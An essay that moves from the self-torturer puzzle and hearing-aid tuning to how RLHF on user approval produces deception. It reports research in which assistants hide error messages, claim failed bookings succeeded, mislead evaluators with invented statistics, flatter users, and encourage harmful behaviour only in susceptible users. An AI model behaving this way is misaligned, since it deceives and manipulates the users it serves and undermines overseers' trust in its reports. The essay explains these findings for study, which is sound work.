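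Other philosophers look for the answer in the series as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the view, associated with Michael Bratman, that a rational person picks a stopping point in advance and keeps to it, because abandoning the plan would lead to regret. Tenenbaum and Raffman think that no fixed plan is necessary. They treat living without serious pain as a vague project, like writing a book. No single hour of work is essential to the book, but a person who skips every hour will not finish it. Similarly, the wearer must stop at one of several acceptable points, even though one more step would have done no harm. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, replies that their argument does not extend to most vague projects and fails for the self-torturer too. Elson worries that such cases may be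 just instances of the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else.

In *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, Portmore accepts that each advance would satisfy the wearer's preferences better than staying put, but argues that the wearer need not advance when they could do so only by responding inappropriately to their reasons.

With a tuning system, unlike with Quinn's wearer, one party chooses the steps and another feels the result. *Against the no-difference argument* (Elga, 2023) considers a case of this kind, in which each of 1,000 people can raise the power of a machine by one level and the victim can't distinguish neighbouring levels. It argues that at least one of these steps must still make the victim worse off. The paper compares two fair lotteries, one over levels 0 to 999 and the other over levels 1 to 1,000. If no single step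 made the victim worse off, swapping the first lottery for the second would be harmless, since it raises every possible result by one level. But levels 1 to 999 have the same chances in both lotteries, so the swap only replaces a one-in-a-thousand chance of no discomfort with the same chance of horrible discomfort, which is clearly worse.

Elga's argument does not show which step is harmful, but a designer only needs to stop treating "the user noticed nothing" as proof that a change was harmless. Bratman's reply is the easiest to build into a device, by limiting how far the setting may move before the user compares it with the original.

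### The dead-zone rule

Engineers who design adaptive controllers face their own version of drift. An adaptive controller estimates some unknown property of a machine while the machine is running, such as the weight a robot arm is carrying. It predicts how the arm will move, measures the error in the prediction, and uses the error to correct the estimate. In the simplest case the error is

e = φ(θ − θ̂) + w

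where θ is the true weight, θ̂ is the estimate, φ is a known signal that depends on the arm's motion, and w is measurement noise. Because of the noise, the error never settles at zero, so the controller goes on adjusting an estimate that may already be right. If the motion reveals little about the weight, nothing corrects these adjustments. The estimate can drift until the machine becomes unstable.

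Under the dead-zone rule of robust adaptive control, the engineer chooses a bound d that the noise never exceeds, and the controller corrects its estimate only when the error e falls outside the range from −d to d. The correction is proportional to how far e lies beyond that range. Noise alone cannot produce such an error, so any correction must move the estimate towards the true value, and it will not overshoot if it is small enough.

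This reduces accuracy, because the controller may never correct an error in the estimate that is too small to push e beyond d. The engineer also has to know how large the noise is to choose d. If d is too small, drift returns, and if d is too large, the controller stops learning while the estimate is still poor.

A comparison shows which option the user prefers but not by how much, so a preference learner can't apply the rule to a single answer. It can repeat the question and act only if a user who was guessing would be unlikely to produce the same result. Suppose a hearing aid offers the same 1 dB change ten times and keeps it only if the user prefers it at least nine times. The table shows what happens when the change is a real improvement.

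| User's accuracy | Chance that the system keeps the change | Answers per 1 dB gained |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | 5% | 190 |
| 75% | 24% | 41 |
| 90% | 74% | 14 |

A user who is only guessing passes this test about 1% of the time, so typical drift over 100 answers falls from 7 dB to 0.3 dB. But the user who is right 61% of the time now needs 190 answers for a single step, and most such users would stop answering before the system had improved anything.

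The test does not protect against a consistent bias. If the new setting always comes second, a user who always picks the second sound will pass ten times out of ten. The test also does not solve Quinn's puzzle, because a user who compares each setting only with the one before never hears the total change. A controller avoids this problem by measuring its error against a fixed target, so many small errors in the same direction eventually add up to one that exceeds d.

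### Satisfied users and unchanged hearing aids

A dead zone reduces accuracy only if the corrections it blocks would have helped. Cunningham, Williams and Goldsmith (2001), in *Effects of Providing and Withholding Postfitting Fine-Tuning Adjustments on Outcome Measures*, tested this with first-time hearing-aid users over five months. Half received as many adjustments as their complaints called for, and the other half received none. At five test sessions, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups in understanding speech in noise, sound quality, satisfaction or reported benefit. They concluded that adjustments of 10 dB or less brought no measurable advantage with the kind of aid and initial fitting they used.

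Cunningham and colleagues ran a pilot study, and a small trial can miss a real benefit. Group averages can also hide a few people whose hearing aids badly needed changing. A later study of 60 new users reported that fine-tuning helped. The pilot result is therefore a reason to doubt the value of small adjustments, but not to ignore complaints.

Patients may feel that an adjustment has worked when nothing has changed. In *The placebo effect and the influence of participant expectation* (2011), 20 experienced users tried two hearing aids with identical acoustic performance, one described as "new" and the other as "conventional". Fifteen preferred the "new" one and the other five had no preference. On average, the 20 users rated the sound quality of the "new" aid 9.1 and the "conventional" aid 8.4. Their scores on a speech test were only slightly higher with the "new" aid, 62.3% against 60.7%,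 which could be chance. The trial was a single session, so it does not show how long the preference would last in everyday use. In a repeat with 16 users, 75% again preferred the "new" aid.

If a tuning system told users that each change was an improvement, they would approve of even the changes that did nothing, so a hill-climbing algorithm would accept nearly every step.

Expectations do not always push people in the same direction. *Would a comprehensive hearing aid fitting process lead to placebo effects* tested 30 experienced users with two sham fittings. One took up to an hour, with several tests and fine-tuning until the user was satisfied, and the other took about five minutes. After each fitting, the audiologist secretly swapped the newly adjusted aids for a pair whose settings never changed, which the participants wore for three weeks. The trial found no placebo effect for the group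 as a whole, as scores were no better after the long fitting than after the short one, either in questionnaires at the end or in 1,235 surveys participants completed on their phones.

Yet 22 of the 30 said that one fitting had performed better in daily life. Fourteen chose the long fitting and eight the short one, a split that could easily arise by chance. On average they rated their certainty at about 7 out of 10, and they gave reasons such as "The first fitting sounded clearer". Definite, sincere answers like these, divided between two identical settings, produce random drift. A system that treated stated certainty as a measure of reliability would give them considerable weight.

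The researchers count all 22 as showing a placebo effect, which may be too strong. The settings were the same, but the sound reaching the eardrum varied somewhat between visits, and eight participants' scores on a speech test differed by more than the test's normal margin of error. Some people may also have had an easier three weeks of listening the second time. A preference based on those differences would have a real cause, but the system still couldn't learn anything about the settings from it.

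Users' feedback does reflect large differences in amplification. *The Effects of Service-Delivery Model and Purchase Price on Hearing-Aid Outcomes* (Humes, Rogers and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial in which researchers randomly assigned older adults to three groups, and 154 completed it. One group received properly fitted aids from an audiologist. A placebo group received the same service, but with aids set to add almost no amplification. After six weeks, 81% of the first group were likely to buy their hearing aids, compared with 36% of the placebo group.

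The third group chose pre-programmed aids without an audiologist's help. Their measured benefit was similar to the first group's, but they were less satisfied and only 55% were likely to buy the aids. A system that tuned itself to satisfaction would therefore have treated the effect of the audiologist's service as an improvement in amplification.

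## What a learner optimises when users judge only what they see

The people who were more willing to buy a hearing aid after good service from an audiologist were responding to something real, but part of it had nothing to do with the amplification. Such errors are systematic, so a system that learns from them moves steadily towards whatever makes a good impression.

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF learns when the user does not see everything the system did. They kept all the other usual idealised assumptions.

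### What the user sees and believes

In one of their examples, an AI assistant installs the drivers for a graphics card and can then either stop or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on the card. The user reads only a log. If the assistant installs CUDA in the normal way, the log records success or failure. But the assistant can also add an instruction that discards error messages, and then a failure doesn't appear in the log.

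Working drivers give the user a utility of 1. Trying to install CUDA as well adds 10 if it succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails. A hidden failure subtracts a further r, because the user can't fix a problem they don't know about. With r = 1, the total utility is 1 for the drivers alone, 11 for a full success, −4 for a logged failure and −5 for a hidden failure.

Now suppose the log mentions the drivers and nothing else. Either the assistant stopped there, or CUDA failed and the error message vanished. A user who thinks these equally likely values the log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. This is its apparent value, and the general formula is

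G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′)

where s is what actually happened and O(s) is what the user sees of it. G(s′) is the utility of a possible explanation s′, and B(s′ | O(s)) is the probability that the user gives to that explanation. The sum runs over all the explanations.

The user compares two results with the Bradley–Terry formula, but with apparent values in place of utilities:

P(s₁ over s₂) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(G_obs(s₁) − G_obs(s₂))))

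A hidden failure appears to be worth −2 and a logged failure −4. With β = 1, the user prefers the hidden failure 88% of the time. If the user could see everything, they would prefer it only 27% of the time, because its true value is 1 lower.

### What the learner recovers

With enough comparisons, the learner can determine the probability P for every pair and calculate the difference between the two apparent values, which is log(P/(1 − P))/β. A learner that assumes the user saw everything treats this as the difference in utility. In the example, it scores the hidden failure 2 points above the logged one. The bias b introduced earlier is 3 for this pair and different for other pairs, so no single correction would fix the scores.

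RLHF then uses the scores to choose a policy, the rule the assistant uses to pick its actions. J(π) is the average utility of what happens under policy π, and J_obs(π) is the average apparent value. The user wants a high J, but training finds the policy with the highest J_obs.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* attributes the problem to the reward model receiving the full record while the user sees only part of it.

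 In the simplest cases, this 2025 paper proposes training the reward model only on what the user saw.

### Looking better and being better

The gap between apparent value and utility can go either way. If a result looks better than it is, the difference is its overestimation error, E⁺. If it looks worse than it is, the difference is its underestimation error, E⁻. For the user who is 50% suspicious of a log that mentions only the drivers, a hidden failure looks like −2 and is really −5, so E⁺ is 3. If the assistant simply stopped, the same log looks like −2 when the truth is 1, so E⁻ is 3. No result has both errors at once, so averaging over everything a policy does gives

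J_obs(π) − J(π) = E⁺(π) − E⁻(π)

where E⁺(π) and E⁻(π) are the policy's average errors.

Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two kinds of failure, each relative to a reference policy, here the one that is truly best for the user. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it increases the average overestimation error while looking at least as good as the reference. It shows overjustification if it improves the user's impression by reducing the average underestimation error but delivers less utility than the reference. The name "overjustification" alludes to a psychological effect in which people come to depend on an outside reward to keep working at a task.

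Their Theorem 4.5 assumes that what happened fully determines what the user sees, that the user chooses by the formula above, and that the learner has unlimited comparisons and finds the policy with the highest J_obs. If this policy is not truly optimal, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to an optimal one.

The proof compares the learned policy with the optimal one. Training maximised J_obs, so the learned policy looks at least as good, but it delivers less utility, which makes its gap J_obs − J larger. This gap equals overestimation minus underestimation, so either overestimation has risen or underestimation has fallen. Higher overestimation counts as deceptive inflation because the policy also looks no worse than the optimal one, and lower underestimation counts as overjustification because utility has also dropped.

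*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality in which the increase in J_obs − J must be at least as large as the loss in utility. This also limits the loss. If no policy could widen the gap by more than half a point, the learned policy could lower the user's utility by at most half a point.

The theorem shows only what must be true if RLHF picks a bad policy, not that it will pick one. If r were 0, hiding a failure wouldn't make the user any worse off, so a policy that hides errors could be optimal and still mislead. Conversely, a policy can be suboptimal even though the user underestimates it. Suppose option A is excellent but looks exactly like B, which is a disaster. Option C is decent but looks like D, which is slightly worse and carries a small risk of ending in B. The learner avoids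 A and picks C. The user underestimates C because, for all they can tell, it might have been D, but they would have been better off with A.

The theorem also doesn't require the assistant to intend anything. The definitions compare averages, and training selects a policy for its score, whether or not anything in the system represents the user's beliefs. A learned policy can even conceal a bad start that the assistant didn't cause. In another of the paper's examples, some runs start in a bad state that the user can't identify at first. The assistant could earn more utility with an action that would also reveal the bad start, but the learned policy takes a lower-utility action that keeps it hidden.

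### Hiding error messages

The table applies these definitions to the CUDA example with r = 1. "Suspicion" is the probability the user assigns to a hidden failure when only the drivers appear in the log.

| Chance that CUDA installs | Policy after installing drivers | Utility | Apparent value, 50% suspicion | Apparent value, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 50% | Install, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
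| 50% | Install, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 10% | Stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 10% | Install, log errors | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10% | Install, hide errors | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |

When the installation works half the time, the best policy is to try it and log any errors. If the user's suspicion is 50%, the learner hides errors instead. This lowers the user's utility by 0.5 but looks better to the user by 1. The average overestimation error rises from 0 to 1.5, so this is deceptive inflation. If the suspicion is 90%, the learner logs errors, as the user would want.

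The switch comes where a silent log looks exactly as bad as an error message. An error message means −4, and a silent log has an apparent value of 1 − h(5 + r), where h is the user's suspicion. Hiding therefore looks better whenever

h < 5/(5 + r)

With r = 1, the threshold is 83%. The assistant hides every error at 82% suspicion and none at 84%, because training picks the highest-scoring policy even when its lead is tiny. If the user minds hidden failures more, less suspicion is needed to prevent them. The threshold is 50% with r = 5 and 10% with r = 45.

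If the installation works only one time in ten, the assistant should stop after the drivers. The learner never finds this policy, whatever the user believes, because hiding errors always looks better than stopping. Stopping always produces the ambiguous log, while hiding errors produces it only when the installation fails and otherwise produces a visible success. When the user's suspicion is below 83%, the assistant hides errors. Above 83%, it attempts an installation that will probably fail and logs the failure, which proves that it hid nothing. This overjustification leaves the user 3.5 worse off than stopping would. The same thing happens at any success rate below one in three, the point at which attempting the installation becomes worthwhile.

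### Printing needless logs

In the second example, the assistant has installed Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. The default command prints a message only if it fails, so a successful installation leaves the same log as no attempt. A "verbose" option also prints details when the installation succeeds, but the user would rather not see them.

NumPy is worth 5 to the user, a failed installation lowers utility by 1, and verbose output lowers the value of a success by r. In the table, r = 1, the chance of success is 50%, and utility is counted from the point where Python is installed. "Trust" is the probability the user assigns to NumPy being installed when only Python appears in the log.

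| Policy after installing Python | Utility | Apparent value, 90% trust | Apparent value, 10% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Install quietly | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Install with verbose output | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Installing quietly is best for the user, but stopping looks better at every level of trust because it produces the same log as a quiet success with no risk of a visible error. A trusting user therefore gets an assistant that does nothing and is credited with a successful install, while a distrustful user gets NumPy about half the time, along with output they didn't want.

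With a success probability of p, the assistant stops when trust exceeds

(p(6 − r) − 1)/5

and uses the verbose option when trust is lower. In the table the threshold is 30%. A user whose trust falls below it gains, since their utility rises from 0 to 1.5, but no level of trust gets them the 2 that quiet installation would bring.

The example also shows that the formal definition of overjustification is broader than its name suggests. At 90% trust, stopping is clearly deceptive inflation. It also counts as overjustification, even though the assistant has made no effort to impress anyone, because it delivers less utility than quiet installation and removes a small underestimation error of 0.25.

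Lang and colleagues checked two settings of each example by training a reward model on a simulated user's choices and computing the highest-scoring policy. In all ten training runs of each setting, standard RLHF produced the policy the formulas predict. The results confirm the algebra, but they are not evidence about real people or trained language models, because the simulated user behaved exactly as the theory assumes.

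### A user who knows the policy

In both examples the user's belief stays fixed when the assistant's behaviour changes. The user remains 50% suspicious even if the assistant hides every failure. Lang and colleagues also consider a user who knows the assistant's policy and how the environment works, and who reasons perfectly from the log. For this user, J_obs equals J.

In the CUDA example with a 50% chance of success, such a user knows when the assistant's policy is to hide errors. If the log mentions only the drivers, the user can therefore conclude that a failure was hidden and value the outcome at −5. The policy's apparent value is then 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3, which equals its true utility and is lower than the 3.5 for logging errors.

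The user can still be wrong about a particular run. Suppose the assistant tosses a coin to decide whether to stop or to install with errors hidden. It then stops in half of all runs, and a quarter of runs end in a hidden failure. Both outcomes leave the same log, so the user gives a hidden failure a probability of one in three and values the log at −1. That value is 4 too high for a hidden failure and 2 too low for a stop. Since stops are twice as common, these mistakes cancel on average. They cancel for any policy, because a perfect reasoner's beliefs, averaged over all the logs, match how often each outcome happens.

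No real user knows this much. In RLHF, people also compare outputs before training has finished changing the policy, so even an accurate belief can become outdated. Developers could collect new comparisons after users discover the hidden errors and become suspicious. In the model, this works when CUDA installs successfully half the time, because the assistant goes back to logging errors. When CUDA installs only one time in ten, the assistant instead makes doomed attempts to prove its honesty. It then never produces the ambiguous log, so users see nothing that might reduce their suspicion.

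People's beliefs about a system affect how they compare its behaviours. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A person who expects the car to drive perfectly may prefer the cliff road, and a car trained on that preference may go over the edge. In the paper's experiment, priming human participants to think differently about a system's abilities significantly changed which behaviour they preferred.

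This complicates Lang and colleagues' model, in which the user judges only what has already happened. Someone who watched the car's whole journey could still misjudge what it would do next time. *RLHS* (2025) argues more generally that uncertainty about future consequences can misdirect RLHF just as a restricted view can.

### Noisy observations and other users

Theorem 4.5 requires the same events always to produce the same observation. That assumption is reasonable for a software log, but less so for a busy reader who notices different lines each time. Suppose a result looks like +6 to the user one time in four and like −2 otherwise, so its average apparent value is 0. With β = 1, the user picks this result 34% of the time over an alternative that always looks like 0, and the learner infers a value of −0.67. If the alternative always looks like −2 instead, the learner infers −1.49, so no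 single score fits both comparisons.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) reports that standard preference learning ranks options by Borda count when something the learner can't see affects the choices. The random part of what a user notices would be one such hidden influence. Borda count is a voting rule that scores an option by how often it beats the others, not by how much. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that it can pass over an option that beats every other head to head. With noisy observations, the learner may therefore no longer maximise average apparent value, and the theorem does not apply. The accounting behind the theorem still holds for any policy that looks at least as good on average as the best one but delivers less.

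The model also makes the learner's task easier by letting it see everything that happened, but a chatbot can't see what its user believes or feels. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) develops theory for a learner that has to estimate such things.

Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't calculate expected utilities over every possible history, and call their choice model optimistic. A learner that knew the user's beliefs could sometimes correct for them. But they show that in some situations no pattern of answers leads standard RLHF to the best policy. Suppose a backup program can make a full copy or a partial one, and both end with the message "done". The full copy is much more useful but occasionally fails with a visible error. The user can't tell the copies apart, so the learner has to give both the same score. If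 "done" scores higher than an error, the program makes partial copies, which never fail, and if "done" scores lower, the program fails on purpose.

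## Language models trained on users' approval

Lang and colleagues tested their formulas on a simulated user. When developers train language models on real people's approval, three things can go wrong. People may approve of a wrong answer because they can't tell that it is wrong. They may like being agreed with, even about things they could check. Or the reward model may give high scores to outputs that people don't like, because its training data contained nothing similar. More time or better evidence would help people notice errors, but would do little about the other two problems.

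### Wrong answers that look right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an early controlled experiment with human evaluators. It used two tasks with known answers, so that what people approved of could be compared with what was right. In one, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. The benchmark had an average of 34 tests per problem, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

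Both models were small, with about seven billion parameters. Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model with RLHF in two ways. One used a task-specific reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments. The other used a general reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers to their own questions. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had checked each program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the benchmark's two easiest tests.

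They then hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the answers, and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs. Evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and didn't know whether the output came from before or after RLHF. They earned $3 instead of $1.50 for judging an answer correctly, and up to $9 for a program. Those judging answers could consult the story, but at about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) it was too long to read in three minutes.

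| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct after RLHF, so correctness explains little of the increase in approval. The last column covers only items that the model got wrong both before and after training. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong after training about 58.5% of questions with two possible answers, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Some of those errors were cases where evaluators were unsure about a correct answer, because "not sure" counted as a rejection.

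Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. A few gullible people don't account for it either, since error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting.

The outputs were harder to fault after RLHF. Arguments for wrong answers had often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence, but they became more consistent. One included invented statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and an evaluator gave these as a reason for agreeing. The new programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one case, the program written after RLHF passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the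 benchmark's tests, though that model's programs usually failed the evaluator's first test.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators much less often.

### What the replication found

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) found serious problems in the experiment's code. During training on the question task, the software cut each story to about 480 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. They used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to check the shortened stories, and it classified 86% to 88% as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. In most cases, therefore, the language model couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't identify it, so training could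 improve little except how the argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then repeated the training with the general reward model and a newer language model, which they asked to reason before answering. This time they gave both models the whole story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer language model but cut the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

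According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team consider the missing information part of the design, because real evaluators also lack time to check long texts. That is a reasonable defence of a reward model that imitates a hurried judge, but a weaker one of hiding most of the story from the language model. The original paper mentions neither restriction.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so Wen's finding that people accepted more wrong answers still stands. But the question task shows what happens when the reward can hardly depend on correctness, and it provides little evidence of how often ordinary RLHF misleads people. The programming result is more reliable because the reward came from running the program, so a correct solution would always have earned it. The software did cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limit programs to 384 tokens, which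 may have encouraged dense code. There were also only ten evaluators, and the rise in their error rates was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

The critics don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They argue that the clearest real cases come from products that learn from their users' reactions, whereas Wen's experiment was meant to represent training on annotators' judgements.

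### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

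OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI later explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it separately. As a simple example of how the changes could still cause flattery together, suppose the training reward scores an honest reply 0.4 higher than a flattering one, and three changes each reduce that lead by 0.15. Any one change alone leaves the honest reply ahead by 0.25, but all three together put the flattering reply ahead by 0.05, so training pushes the model towards flattery.

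Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, and its other evaluations looked good. A small group of users also tried the new version in an A/B test, and OpenAI released the update because they seemed to like it. Its A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a user who rewarded flattery in the training data would probably reward it in the test too. OpenAI has since said it will block launches over problems of this kind even when A/B tests look good, and will give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

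The incident is good evidence that a model can please users in a trial and still be worse for them. The evidence about the thumbs ratings is weaker, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and its account includes no comparison of the update with and without the new signal.

### How training amplifies a small bias

A slight preference for agreement among annotators can produce a model that agrees most of the time. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse prompts in which a user expresses a false belief, so that a reply either agrees with it or corrects it. Given RLHF's penalty for straying from the starting model, the best solution has a known form. Training multiplies the starting probability of each reply y by exp(κr(y)), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Here r(y) is the reward model's score and κ measures how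 hard training pushes towards high scores. It follows that

(odds of agreeing after training)/(odds before) = m₁/m₀

where m₁ is the average of exp(κr) over the starting model's agreeing replies and m₀ is the same average over its corrections.

Suppose annotators prefer the agreeing reply in 55% of comparisons, and all replies of the same kind get the same score. With β = 1, the Bradley–Terry formula scores agreeing replies higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If the model initially agrees 20% of the time, the odds of agreement are 1 to 4. With κ = 10, training multiplies those odds by exp(2), or about 7.4, and the model agrees 65% of the time. With κ = 20, it agrees 93% of the time. The reward model has learned the annotators' slight preference accurately, but training on it can make the model agree almost every time. If the annotators had preferred corrections by the same margin, training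 with κ = 10 would have reduced agreement from 20% to 3%.

When replies vary in quality, whether light training increases or reduces agreement depends on the average log-odds of the agreeing reply winning across pairs of agreeing and correcting replies, not on which kind wins more comparisons. If agreeing replies win 55% of the time against nine corrections out of ten, but only 5% of the time against an unusually good tenth, the average is 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 2.94, or −0.11. Training then reduces agreement even though annotators favoured it in most pairings. Harder training gives more weight to the highest-scoring replies, so a few very persuasive agreeing replies can increase sycophancy even if corrections score better on average.

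Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a mistaken suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", to factual questions. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then generated several replies to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Generating more replies increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

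These reward models usually scored the correction higher, but training on their scores would make a large minority of answers worse. The experiment does not show where the bias came from, because it measured the reward models and not the annotators. A reward model that cannot identify the right answer could also score a confidently stated mistake higher, even if every annotator preferred the truth.

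Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the reply, because that person may share the misconception. They have not tested this, but ChatGPT's thumbs ratings and Chatbot Arena's votes both come from the people who wrote the prompts.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. The developer subtracts ln(m₁/m₀)/κ from the score of every agreeing reply, or nothing if that number is negative. In the example above, the penalty is 0.2, and the model goes back to agreeing 20% of the time. To apply the penalty, the developer needs to know which users are mistaken and which replies endorse the mistake, even if only by implication. They prove that the penalty works under their assumptions but did not train a model with it.

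### Learning which users to mislead

Users differ in the behaviour they reward, and a model can learn to tell them apart. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The conversations covered therapy-style support, travel bookings, advice about risky choices, and politics.

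In the booking conversations, the chatbot's booking tool failed, but users couldn't see this and gave poor ratings if the chatbot mentioned an error. The chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip. This is deceptive inflation, much like the hidden error messages in Lang and colleagues' example. In the therapy conversations, by contrast, users who were tempted by drugs or violence could read the whole reply. They rated it highly because it encouraged them, so showing them more of what the chatbot did would not have changed their ratings.

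At first, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by giving most users sounder judgement. In one version, only 2% of users were susceptible, and the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the others appropriate advice. It identified the susceptible users from background descriptions that hinted at whether a user was gullible and dependent on the chatbot, or independent.

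A short calculation shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose a harmful reply gains a points of reward from a susceptible user and loses b points with anyone else. If the model treats everyone alike and a share f of users is susceptible, the harmful reply pays off only when

fa > (1 − f)b

With f at 2%, the gain must be more than 49 times the loss. If the conversation reveals who is susceptible, the model can give the harmful reply only to them, and any gain is enough. Even an imperfect clue greatly reduces the gain required. If the clue appears in 90% of susceptible users' conversations and 5% of other users', then 27% of the users who show it are susceptible, and the gain needs to be only 2.7 times the loss.

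Targeting also makes the behaviour harder to find. A tester who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no susceptible user. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. When Williams and colleagues mixed safety examples into the training, the models did better on safety tests but remained nearly as harmful in the simulated conversations. Using another language model to filter out problematic conversations worked better but sometimes left subtler forms of manipulation.

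These results show that a small model can learn to target people when its training data contains a usable clue, but not how often real chatbots do so. The researchers planted the clue and acknowledge that some of their simulated feedback was unrealistic, particularly in the conversations about risky choices. Real users may reveal less about themselves in one conversation, although a chatbot with a long memory would have more information about them.

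### Why thumbs-up signals mislead

Meta tried learning from real users' reactions while developing chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions, eight of them released after the public launch in July 2024. The team trained models to predict how users would react to a reply, including whether they would give it a thumbs-up and whether they would continue the conversation within ten minutes. In a small study, both predictions agreed well with a reward model based on annotators' comparisons, but the team still judged them unfit to be optimised directly.

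One reason is delayed feedback. A user who asks for help planning a party may get a useful question about the budget, answer it and then receive a plan. Users often gave a thumbs-up to the final, concrete answer but left the question that made it possible unrated. A model trained on these reactions learns that long answers earn more approval than clarifying questions.

Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night. The thumbs-up may be a sincere response to a good conversation, but attaching it to the last message mistakenly credits the pleasantries for the help that came before them. Nie and colleagues connect this with the sycophancy in GPT-4o.

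The ratio of positive to negative reactions also varied widely between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. Suppose 90% of reactions to role-play are positive, but only 60% of reactions to images. A model can then predict reactions fairly well by recognising the type of conversation, without learning what makes one reply better than another. Users' moods also carry over from earlier in the conversation, and the models gave too much weight to signs of earlier satisfaction and too little to the latest reply.

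These errors are systematic, so feedback from more users would not remove them. The team therefore used the predictions only to help choose which of several candidate replies to include as training examples. This limits the damage because the predictions can only affect the choice among replies the chatbot already produces, whereas direct optimisation would keep pushing the chatbot towards whatever scored highest.

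### A reward model pushed beyond its data

Version 12 failed even though its main reward model was based on trained annotators' judgements of which replies were more engaging. Before each release, Nie and colleagues measured the new version's win rate, the share of prompts on which the reward model scored its reply above the previous version's. Successful versions usually won 50% to 65% of the time. Version 12 won on 70.7% of prompts from real users, which should have meant an unusually large improvement, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testing.

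The team then ran a seven-day A/B test that randomly assigned users to the new version or the current one. It measured engagement breadth (the average share of periods in which a user was active) and engagement depth (the average amount of activity among people who used the chatbot). With version 12, breadth rose by a negligible 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%. The previous version had raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%.

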